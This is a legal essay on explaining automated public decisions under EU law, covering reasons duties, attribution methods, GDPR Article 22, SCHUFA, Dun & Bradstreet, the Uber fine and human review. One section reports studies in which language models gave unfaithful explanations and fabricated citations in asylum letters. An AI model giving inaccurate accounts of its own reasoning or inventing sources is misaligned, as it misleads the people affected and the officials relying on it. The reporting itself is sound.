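It is harder to say what would satisfy the duty to give reasons. Suppose the officer checks the label against the file and finds a separate ground for refusal, such as a forged document. He could write complete reasons without mentioning the software, even though it led him to look. If he does have to mention it, it is unclear whether he must give only the label or also the data behind it, the threshold and the system's error rate. The visa judgment supports naming the source and the specific ground, but it doesn't settle the rest. The EU has since added rights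 to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act and, through the Court's *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, in data protection law, each with its own conditions.

National law is sometimes clearer. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) compares how different legal systems would treat the same hypothetical cases. In one case, an authority refuses a commercial licence, citing only the "negative opinion" of an AI program and the public interest. Nearly all the legal systems would treat this refusal as unlawful. Dutch law is unusually specific about the reasons required. The authority must explain the part the algorithm played, the choices made about its input data, and how those data led to the outcome.

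Legal systems differ on whether an authority can supply missing reasons once a case is in court. English law allows it, and US law does to some extent. Italian courts would still annul the decision, because they judge it by what it contained when the authority issued it. The Italian approach better fits the purpose of the duty to give reasons, since someone who gets the reasons only in court had to decide without them whether to sue. But it can force an authority to repeat a decision that was correct.

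### A worked example: four ways to explain a suspension

Another invented claimant lives in a neighbouring city, where the benefits office uses a much simpler model. The model counts how often in the past two years he changed his address, sent in an income declaration late, or had someone join or leave his household. It combines the three counts as follows:

log-odds = −2.0 + 1.2 × address changes + 0.8 × late declarations + 0.5 × household changes

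Log-odds are another way to express a probability. A probability *p* has log-odds of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to a probability. The software flags every file with a risk above 0.75, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1.10.

The claimant moved twice, sent in one declaration late and then took in his adult daughter. His log-odds are −2.0 + 2.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.7, which is a risk of about 0.85, so the software flags his file. With a slightly different history, the result might have changed:

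| Change to his history | Log-odds | Risk | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 0.85 | Yes |
| One address change fewer | 0.5 | 0.62 | No |
| No late declaration | 0.9 | 0.71 | No |
| No household change | 1.2 | 0.77 | Yes |

The office suspends his benefit. Under the law in this example, it may do so only if the household's income is above €2,400 a month. It could explain the suspension with a feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs:

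> Your risk score was 0.85. Your two address changes added 2.4 points on the model's internal scale, your late declaration 0.8 and the change in your household 0.5. Your address changes made up about 65% of the points added.

It could instead use a counterfactual explanation. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, define this as the smallest change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. Here there are two candidates:

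> If you had moved once instead of twice, your risk would have been 0.62 and our software would not have flagged your file.

> If you had sent in your declaration on time, your risk would have been 0.71 and our software would not have flagged your file.

Both statements are true, and each changes one count by one, so the office can't use the definition to choose between them. But the first may make the claimant feel that the office is punishing him for moving house, while the second makes the suspension look like his own fault. An office that wanted to avoid complaints would probably send the second.

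A legally adequate statement of reasons would look quite different:

> We are suspending your housing benefit from 1 May under section 12 of the Housing Benefit Act. Section 12 allows this when the adults in a household together earn more than €2,400 a month. Your payslips show that you earn €1,500. According to the address register, your daughter has lived with you since 3 February, and tax records show that she earns €1,150. Together you earn €2,650. You told us on 14 April that she keeps her wages for herself, but section 12 counts every adult's earnings, whether or not they share them. Our risk-scoring software selected your file for checking, but we did not use its score as evidence of your income. You can object in writing within six weeks.

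He can learn only from this letter whether the legal condition for a suspension is met. He can check each step, and he knows what would prove the office wrong. If his daughter lost her job in March, the household earns €1,500 and the suspension is unlawful, even though his risk is still 0.85. If he had moved only once, the software would not have flagged him, but the household would still be over the limit.

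Relying on the attribution would even mislead him, because he would spend his appeal explaining why he had moved. Only one of the three inputs, the household change, is relevant to the legal condition, and only because of his daughter's wages, which the model doesn't use. That input contributed least to his score, and the software would have flagged him without it.

The first tenant's office couldn't have written a letter like this, because nobody there had checked whether she met any condition for a suspension. If the official had tried, he would have noticed this before the payments stopped.

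### What attribution methods can establish for complex models

In the worked example, anyone with a calculator can see what each input does. A large neural network combines its inputs in too many ways for that, so developers use separate methods to explain its outputs. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those results. The simple model is easy to read, but it only approximates the original for similar inputs. SHAP takes the difference between a person's score and an average score and divides it among the inputs. Each input's share depends on how much the output changes when that input is added to different combinations of the others.

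These methods can show which inputs a model responds to, and this helps developers find errors. If an applicant's nationality regularly accounted for a large part of the score, an authority would have good reason to suspect discrimination. The methods can also show that a score depended on an entry in the address register.

They are less informative about how much each input matters, since this depends on what the claimant is compared with. In the worked example, the address changes count most when the office compares the claimant with someone who has a blank record. Suppose that claimants in this city move 1.5 times on average and that late declarations and household changes are very rare. Against that average, the moves add only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, less than the 0.8 for the late declaration, so the late declaration becomes the main factor, although neither the model nor the man's record has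 changed.

Inputs that interact cause another problem. A model might give a risk of 0.85 to people who have had both an address change and a household change, and 0.10 to everyone else. SHAP would compare someone who had both with someone who had neither, and credit each change with half of the difference, or 0.375. This divides the total fairly, but it could suggest that each change was suspicious by itself, when neither raises the risk without the other.

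No attribution shows that an input is accurate, that it causes fraud, or that the law allows the authority to consider it. Láncos regards the gap between correlation and cause as a basic difficulty. Statements of reasons link facts to a conclusion, whereas these models rely on patterns in which facts merely occur together. Ferrari Zumbini describes a related change in how authorities reason. Officials traditionally apply a rule to the facts to reach a conclusion, but with machine learning the authority starts with the conclusion and has to reconstruct what might support it.

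She adds that some faults become visible only across many decisions. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the authorities' risk model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. A family with a full explanation of its own score might have noticed that nationality played a part, but it couldn't have seen how the authorities treated everyone else.

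### Górski's case for justification

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people need a justification more than a technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the "context of discovery", which is how someone actually arrives at a conclusion, and the "context of justification", which is the case they can make for it. Attribution methods belong to the context of discovery. Górski thinks a right to an explanation should also cover the justification, meaning the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the outcome.

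Górski thinks many technical explanations of AI systems are much like a description of a judge's mood or the firing of her neurons, which nobody expects in a judgment. Judges also rely on expert witnesses, as a bank relies on a credit score. A Polish court may follow an expert's opinion in nearly every case, but it can't justify a judgment merely by noting that the expert gave an opinion. Górski likewise expects a bank to justify its decision by more than the fact that it received a score.

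Górski also draws on tests with lawyers. In one, researchers showed them texts in which an AI system had highlighted the passages that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. Tax lawyers had similar trouble with technical explanations. A benefit claimant is unlikely to do better than trained lawyers. Górski calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction" because organisations can formally comply with the rules without helping anyone.

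His example is private lending, but the argument is stronger for public authorities. A lender is largely free to refuse a customer it considers risky, so a high risk can itself be the reason for refusal. A benefits office needs a legal ground for its decision, and a high risk isn't one in the worked example.

The weakness of justification is that an authority can produce it for a decision it took for other reasons. Suppose the office suspends only people with foreign names, and afterwards finds a valid ground in each file. Every claimant would receive a correct justification. The discrimination would show only in how the office chose the files, which falls within Górski's context of discovery. He accepts that technical explanations are useful to developers and auditors, and his argument is mainly about what to send to the customer. The division is less neat for public authorities, because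 someone who suspects discrimination also needs evidence about the selection.

### Reasons written by language models

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, write fluent reasons in seconds. Górski suggests that they could in principle draft justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against their errors. An authority might use an LLM to recommend a decision, to write the letter explaining it, or both.

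The reasons given for a decision may be false. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* describes a British case in which a judge found that a letter refusing asylum cited a government policy document that apparently never existed. He thought the references bore the hallmarks of AI and said that, if so, this was "an extremely serious failing" by the Home Office, the British interior ministry. False reasons are a defect whether a person or an AI system wrote them. *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that a Federal Court judge in Canada held that a "phantom" citation undermined a decision to remove a man's refugee status.

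Claimants can look up a citation, but errors in a summary that only the official has read are much harder for them to notice. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, reports that the Home Office uses AI in every asylum decision to summarise cases and search its policies. It found that claimants are not told about this, and that the ministry's subject experts checked 0.3% of the case summaries produced between April and July. An official could sincerely give reasons based on a summary that misstates the claimant's story.

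A model's explanation can be factually correct and still not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation that does reflect this process "faithful". In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested the faithfulness of explanations from 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

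Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short descriptions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was about to quit, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar question in which at most two details differed, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the improvement as a share of the greatest improvement possible:

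(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the explanation would have provided 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the actual figures ranged from 11% to about 37%. The explanations from all 18 models therefore contained information about the models' behaviour, but most of the possible improvement was missing.

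Some explanations misled the predictors. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, explaining that it would avoid acting because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

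A benefits office could mislead a claimant in the same way, by telling her that it always suspends payments after a missed deadline when the model had responded to something else. But the researchers found little sign that models were generally hiding social bias. In the income questions, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to race, sex or age did not.

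Other researchers are more sceptical. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanation of its answer is unlikely to come from introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as the answer, without access to information about how it arrived at that answer. Mayne and colleagues have some evidence against the strongest version of this view. Models' explanations of their own answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so the explanations seem to draw on some information about the model itself.

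Models may do worse when they are asked what would have changed their answer. *LLMs don't know their own decision boundaries* (2025), a conference paper cited in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), calls such counterfactual explanations unreliable. A claimant who asked a model what she should have done differently might therefore follow its advice and still lose her benefit.

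Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and may explain themselves better. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear improvement with size among proprietary models, so an authority shouldn't assume that newer models give better explanations. The questions in that study were also much simpler than those a benefit file raises, and none required the model to apply a statute.

When officials make a decision themselves and use a language model only to write the letter, the model has no access to their reasons unless they enter them. It will produce a plausible case for whatever outcome they enter, so they no longer have to work out whether they can justify it. The duty to give reasons could still make them do this if they first wrote down the rule and the decisive facts, and used the model only to improve the wording.

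Plausible reasons may also discourage people from appealing. In *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, Henning and Langenbach found in an experiment with 4,250 people that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had made them. This is welcome when the reasons are sound, but fluent reasons that are wrong could lead people to accept decisions they should challenge.

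### Do officials' own reasons fare any better?

People also come up with reasons after they have made a decision. An official may distrust a claimant because of her accent and then cite a missing form to justify refusing her. Láncos notes that human decisions can rest on hunches, prejudice or even the results of a favourite football team. If the law accepts officials' reasons without knowing how they actually reached their decisions, it may seem unfair to demand more of software.

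This reply is right about what the duty requires. Courts ask whether the stated facts are true and whether the law allows the decision on those facts. They can ask this about any statement of reasons, whoever drafted it, and they don't require a record of the official's thoughts. A letter that correctly applies section 12 is not unlawful merely because a model suggested the wording.

The reply is a weaker defence of relying only on reasons written by a model. An official who gives a reason can answer questions about it and may feel bound to treat the next claimant the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model may produce a different answer and a different explanation when someone enters the same file twice.

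An authority that has kept the model and the input data can rerun a case with a different name on the file, as often as necessary, and see whether the outcome changes. It can't do this with an official, who would remember the case. The test could reveal discrimination that doesn't show in a correct letter, even if the model's own explanations are unreliable. But the duty to give reasons doesn't clearly oblige an authority to run such a test or to tell the claimant the result.

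## Data protection rights to an explanation and to human intervention

The GDPR gives people another way to find out how software affected them. It binds any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data (a "controller"), including the tenant's benefits office, even though national law governs her housing benefit. She can use it to see the data the office holds about her. Her stronger rights, to an explanation and to human intervention, depend mainly on Article 22, which restricts solely automated decisions. An official suspended her payments, so the office will argue that Article 22 doesn't apply.

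### The tests in Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition, so a controller can break the rule even if nobody invokes it. The Court held this in the leading judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved.

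A court or regulator has to work through five questions:

1. Is there a decision? The Court reads the word broadly, and even the calculation of a score can qualify. The suspension of a benefit certainly does.
2. Is the decision solely automated? It is if no person has a meaningful part in it. This is the difficult question in the tenant's case.
3. Does it have legal or similarly significant effects? A legal effect changes someone's rights, and Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, gives the refusal of a social benefit as an example. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a similarly significant effect. A flag that only leads to a routine check probably falls short.
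4. Does an exception apply? A controller may decide by automated means alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.
5. Which safeguards follow? The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A controller that bases such decisions on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

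### Decisions authorised by law

Public authorities mostly have to rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law. They rarely grant benefits under a contract, and consent is valid only if people give it freely, which is doubtful when an applicant needs the benefit to pay rent. The exception is potentially wide. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion, so a parliament could allow software to suspend benefits without any official being involved.

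However, the law must authorise the automated decision itself. In *SCHUFA*, the referring German court doubted whether a national provision was sufficient, because the provision regulated the use of credit scores but not their calculation. Similarly, a statute that only empowers a benefits office to suspend payments probably doesn't authorise software to suspend them without human involvement.

A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. Article 22 lists people's rights to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision only for the contract and consent exceptions, which could have left them with weaker protection against the state than against a bank. But the CJEU held that such a law must provide for at least the same three rights. It must also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. National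 law also can't set aside the GDPR's general principles, such as data accuracy.

The right to human intervention applies after an automated decision. If a law allowed automatic suspensions, the tenant's payments would stop before she could ask for an official to review her case. The GDPR gives the office a month to tell her what it has done about the request, and two more if the matter is complex. She could easily be behind with the rent by then, unless national law kept the payments going.

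Parallel rules apply to EU bodies and the police. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions, closely follows Article 22, except that only EU law can authorise an automated decision. Article 11 of Directive 2016/680 covers the police and other criminal-justice authorities. It prohibits solely automated decisions that have adverse legal effects or significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and provides at least for human intervention. But the directive's right of access doesn't include information about a system's logic. If the office passed the tenant's file to the police, she could learn less about what their software did with it.

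### SCHUFA: when a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights because they were trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

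If the Court had accepted this argument, OQ could hardly have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't taken, and the lender generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court therefore held that a score is itself an automated decision if it "plays a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

This doesn't mean that every score is a decision. As Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out, the Court relied on the referring court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. In OLG Nürnberg (2025), an order giving its provisional view of an appeal, the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg similarly required more than a possibility that a score influenced the outcome. According to the order's published headnotes, Article 22 doesn't cover a score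 that the recipient treats as just one criterion.

It is less clear what the ruling means for an official who follows a score. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection between an agency and a bank. The benefits office is responsible for both running the software and suspending the payments, so there is no such gap. It could argue that *SCHUFA* does not apply to decisions taken within a single organisation.

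This argument isn't very convincing. If Article 22 still applies when a bank employee nearly always follows an outside agency's score, it is hard to see why it shouldn't apply when an official nearly always follows a score from the office's own computer. Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a similar comparison on the day of the judgment, noting that AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions (DataGuidance's *Hamburg* (2023)).

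A court would still need to establish how much the official relied on the score. Suppose the software flags 200 files in a month and he suspends payments in 196 of them. That 98% rate resembles the banks' behaviour in *SCHUFA*. But if he had visited every household and found a breach of the rules in all 196, he would only have used the score to choose which households to visit. In the tenant's case, he suspended the payments the same morning without knowing what had caused the score, so the score almost certainly determined his decision.

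### What counts as meaningful human involvement

The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines on automated decisions in 2017 and revised them in 2018. The guidelines call for more than a token review, by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital marketing, reports that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), added in a March 2025 draft that reviewers must actually overrule the system when there is reason to.

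An official can fail these tests even with full legal power. The official in the tenant's case could have rejected the flag, but he couldn't see what had caused the high score. In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, the consultant Hennis (2026) suggests checking whether reviewers know why the system flagged a particular person and have the time, training and standing to disagree.

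Courts have examined whether an organisation's procedure matches its own description. Uber said that its staff carried out reviews before acting against drivers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found on the facts that these reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions.

The AP later fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, and published the decision on 21 August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the accounts permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while locked out. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the AP handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

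The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, reports that Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 and failed to give drivers the information about the automated decisions that Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the practice but appealed against the fine, so a court may still overturn or reduce it. According to Hennis, Uber says that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

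The decision is useful to benefit claimants because it treated a temporary block on suspicion of fraud as serious enough for Article 22. A benefits office could hardly argue that a suspension doesn't count because payments might later resume. But the case doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough. CNIL, the French authority that worked with the AP on the case, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that there was a "complete absence of human intervention". The tenant's case is harder because an official was involved, though only slightly.

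Public authorities may also face a lower risk of fines than companies, because each member state decides whether its regulator can fine them. For companies, the GDPR caps fines for infringements of this kind at 4% of worldwide turnover, and Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its turnover in 2025.

### The Commission's proposal to reword Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The article would list the conditions under which a controller may decide by automated means alone, rather than give people a right. The three exceptions would remain, but a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. According to PPC Land, this text would have changed the analysis in Uber's case.

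The new wording would matter less to a benefits office, which would still need a law authorising its automated decisions. But it could make people less aware that they can object. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were already unaware of their right to human intervention.

The change was still a proposal when PPC Land reported on the Uber fine in August 2026, and Rijo's October explainer describes the original Article 22 as the current law. The United Kingdom has already replaced its version with more permissive rules.

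### What people can learn under Articles 13 to 15

The GDPR requires controllers to inform people when they collect data from them (Article 13), when they get the data elsewhere, such as from an address register (Article 14), and when people ask (Article 15). In all three cases, controllers must disclose any automated decision-making within the meaning of Article 22, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing for the person.

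The articles require this "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. A controller may therefore also explain other uses of a score, but it is doubtful that people can insist on it. The Austrian legal database gesetzefinden.at (2026) records a case that reached the country's Supreme Administrative Court in June 2026. The lower court had held that the right to information about the logic exists only if Article 22 applies.

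The right to see one's own data doesn't have this condition, so even if Article 22 doesn't apply, the tenant can ask for the register entry that the software used and for her score, because information that a controller generates about someone is personal data too. She can also have wrong data corrected. Seeing the entry could be enough in a simple case, since she would probably guess why the registration of a second adult had caused trouble. However, authorities don't always have to notify people of data they obtain under a specific law, and national law can restrict access rights to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security.

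### Dun & Bradstreet: what an explanation must contain

The CJEU explained what "meaningful information" is in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court and lost in October 2019, but still gave her no more information. When CK tried to have the judgment enforced, the City of Vienna rejected her request on the ground that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough.

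What the agency had told her was strange. It said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. This didn't fit the assessment on which the phone company had relied. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive at least the following:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula
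- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data led to the same value
- a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information

The CJEU took a different approach and held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't understand them. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used, however complex the system is. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

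The words "actually applied" meant that, if the phone company had received a different assessment from the one CK saw, the agency had to explain the one the phone company received. A plausible account of how such scores usually work would not have been enough. The wording should also rule out an explanation that a language model makes up afterwards.

If Article 22 applied to the tenant's case, the benefits office could meet the standard in a few lines:

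> Your score rose from 22 to 87 in March because the address register showed a second adult at your address whom you had not declared. Entries like this raise a score steeply. Without it, your score would have stayed at 22 and our software would not have flagged your file.

She would still need a proper statement of reasons, because this letter doesn't name a legal condition for the suspension. The Court linked the explanation to people's rights to express a view on an automated decision and contest it, but the case did not concern a public authority's duty to apply the right statute.

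Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, if it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that EU law precludes this, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The benefits office therefore couldn't refuse an explanation by pointing to a confidentiality clause in its contract with the software company. But the tenant might have to trust a judge's reading of documents she hadn't seen herself, and the judge might need an expert to understand them.

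The procedure can also take years. CK won her case in 2019 and was still trying to enforce the judgment when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025. By contrast, an Austrian order of May 2025, reported by Rijo, gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met the new standard.

### The German judgments of October 2026

German courts had to apply both rulings to SCHUFA. In September 2026 the law professor Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, complained that the civil courts had mostly found new arguments for their old positions. One exception was the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth (2025)), which ordered an agency to explain which data had influenced a score and with what weight. It also accepted that people could claim compensation for the sense of powerlessness caused by opaque automated processing.

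On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four similar cases. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each of the four claimants a letter listing the data it held, the scores it had passed on over the previous year and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past payment defaults or recent credit applications. The claimants wanted to know more about how SCHUFA had calculated the scores. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden had ruled at least partly in their favour, and SCHUFA appealed.

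SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the Dresden court. News reports differed on who had won. *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026) reported a decision in favour of the "data collectors", while the headline *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) described a defeat for SCHUFA. Both were partly right. The right to an explanation covers a score only if a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on it, and the Dresden court now has to check this for each score. The claimants also have to reword two parts of their requests that the judges found too vague.

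The judges also questioned whether the right covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. If no bank or shop receives that score, it can hardly determine a decision about the consumer.

But the judges rejected, as a general defence, SCHUFA's argument that it couldn't explain how it weighed the data without revealing a protected algorithm. For every score that proves decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. This seems to go further than the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the Court spoke of understanding which data the controller had used.

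The judges also criticised six higher regional courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. This matters for the tenant, who can't show how the official dealt with her file because only the office has the records. Under the GDPR, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the data protection principles. So once she has shown that the official suspended her payments within hours of the flag, a court would have good reason to ask the office what else he had looked at. But the German judgments concern private companies and don't settle how courts should treat an official's work.

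### What a cursory signature can take away

The tenant's rights under the GDPR could vary a great deal with what the official did that morning:

| How the payments stop | Does Article 22 apply? | What she can demand under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The software stops them and nobody looks at the file | Yes. The decision is unlawful unless a law authorises it and provides safeguards. | Her data, an explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
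| The official confirms the flag within seconds | Probably, because his involvement isn't meaningful | The same, if she can get a regulator or court to establish what happened |
| The official reads the file but gives the score a lot of weight | Unclear. It depends on whether the score played a determining role. | Her data and score, but an explanation only if Article 22 applies |
| The official asks about the brother and decides on her answer | No | Her data and score |

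The official who confirms the flag within seconds is the biggest problem. He adds almost nothing to the software's decision, but because his name is on the letter, the office can claim that a person decided. If nobody disproves this, the tenant loses her right to an explanation and the office no longer needs a law that authorises automated decisions. An authority can therefore reduce its legal duties by adding a quick and useless human check. The risk is considerable, since experiments suggest that people often follow a machine's advice even when free to reject it.

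Regulators and courts could reduce this risk by asking for evidence of the official's work, such as how long he spent on each file, what he opened and how often he rejected a flag. An office that couldn't produce such evidence would have to treat its decisions as solely automated. This follows naturally from the regulators' criteria, but the Court of Justice hasn't yet ruled on a case in which an official of the same authority signed off a score.

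If Article 22 doesn't apply, the tenant still has some rights besides access and correction. She can object to the scoring for reasons related to her own situation, and the office must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. National administrative law may also entitle her to a hearing and to reasons. But she can use these rights only if she knows she was scored. The specific duty to tell people about automated decisions is tied to Article 22, so without it she may get only a general privacy notice on the city's website. The letter she received mentioned only "irregularities", which gave her no particular reason to ask about software.

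## Whether anyone has a right to a human decision-maker

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, but the EU or a member state can authorise them by law, and the EU legislature can reword the article, as the Commission has proposed. A right in the Charter would be much harder to take away, but no article of the Charter gives people a right to have a human decide their case. Article 41 requires fair and impartial handling without specifying that a human must do it. Article 47 guarantees access to an independent tribunal, which lawyers have so far taken to mean human judges, but a court hears the case only after the authority has decided it. Anyone who claims a right to a human decision-maker must therefore show that other rights imply it.

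### Four arguments for an implied right

The arguments work better for some decisions than for others. A simpler case than the tenant's suspension, also invented, is that of a taxpayer with one job and nothing to deduct. The tax office's software takes the €30,000 that his employer reported, subtracts an allowance of €10,000, applies a rate of 20% and sends him a bill for €4,000 without any official looking at it.

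**Human dignity** is inviolable under Article 1 of the Charter. German constitutional lawyers take this to mean that the state may never treat a person as a mere object, and someone sorted by a software score may well feel treated like one. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of those decisions.

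The tax bill doesn't seem to offend anyone's dignity. The suspension might, because the office took away the tenant's rent money without asking her anything. But an official did that, and he would have treated her no better if he had acted on an anonymous tip. Her complaint is that nobody considered her as an individual, and adding a person to the process doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, avoids relying on dignity because it is too vague. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), he cites a survey of US Supreme Court opinions that found the justices using the word in five senses. Courts also have reason to be cautious because dignity can't be balanced against other interests. If it required a human decision-maker, even the tax bill would be unlawful. Dignity is therefore a weak basis for a general right, though it might rule out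 full automation in extreme cases.

The right to be heard better supports the case for a human decision-maker. A hearing can correct mistakes only if someone can take in an unexpected answer. If the tenant had to reply on an online form that offered only "second adult: yes/no", she couldn't explain that her brother was staying for six weeks. *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act* (Kastanas and Pavlidis, 2025) gives a similar example of software that rejects disability claims using rigid thresholds and leaves applicants no chance to describe their circumstances.

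The taxpayer has little to say at a hearing, provided that he can object if his employer reported the wrong wage. In the tenant's case, the argument supports letting her explain herself before the suspension to someone who can call it off. It is less clear that the listener must be human. Language models can now read a letter about a visiting brother and respond sensibly, and the Court of Justice has not decided whether that could count as a hearing. Still, the argument has a firm legal basis, because EU law already recognises the right to a hearing. It secures a right to have one's explanation read and answered before an adverse decision, and for now an official nearly always does this.

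In the dispute over the imported microscope, the Court applied a duty of **careful examination** of the individual case. Software can meet this duty for the tax bill, probably better than a tired official, because only the wage matters and the employer has reported it. The fraud software has only the data its designers gave it, so it can't find out why the brother moved in, whereas an official can ring the tenant. The duty therefore supports human involvement whenever something outside the data could change the result. It would support less human involvement if software became better at finding such facts, so it protects careful work, whether a human or software does it.

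**Discretion** is an authority's freedom to choose between lawful outcomes. If a statute provides that an office "may" suspend payments, the office has discretion and must use it, for example by considering whether a warning would be enough. It has no such choice when applying tax rates. Kastanas and Pavlidis point out that the designers of an AI system decide which factors count and how much, often without officials noticing. Discretion then passes from officials to developers, who have different incentives and no democratic mandate.

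An authority could answer that it exercises its discretion in advance, when it approves the software's rules, just as officials have long worked from internal guidelines. But guidelines normally leave room for exceptions, and software that acts alone can make only the exceptions someone thought of. Galetta and Hofmann also think it almost impossible to separate genuine discretion from the ordinary vagueness of legal language. If the office may suspend payments on "reasonable suspicion", deciding what is reasonable also takes judgment. Discretion is therefore a good reason for a human decision-maker where a national statute or court recognises it as one, but no article of the Charter protects it directly.

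### The judgment on air-passenger data

The strongest judicial support for human review in EU law comes from the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send booking data, such as itineraries and payment details, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software checks every passenger against police databases and preset criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. If the software reports a match, a member of staff must review it before the unit passes the data to the authorities that can act on it. A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

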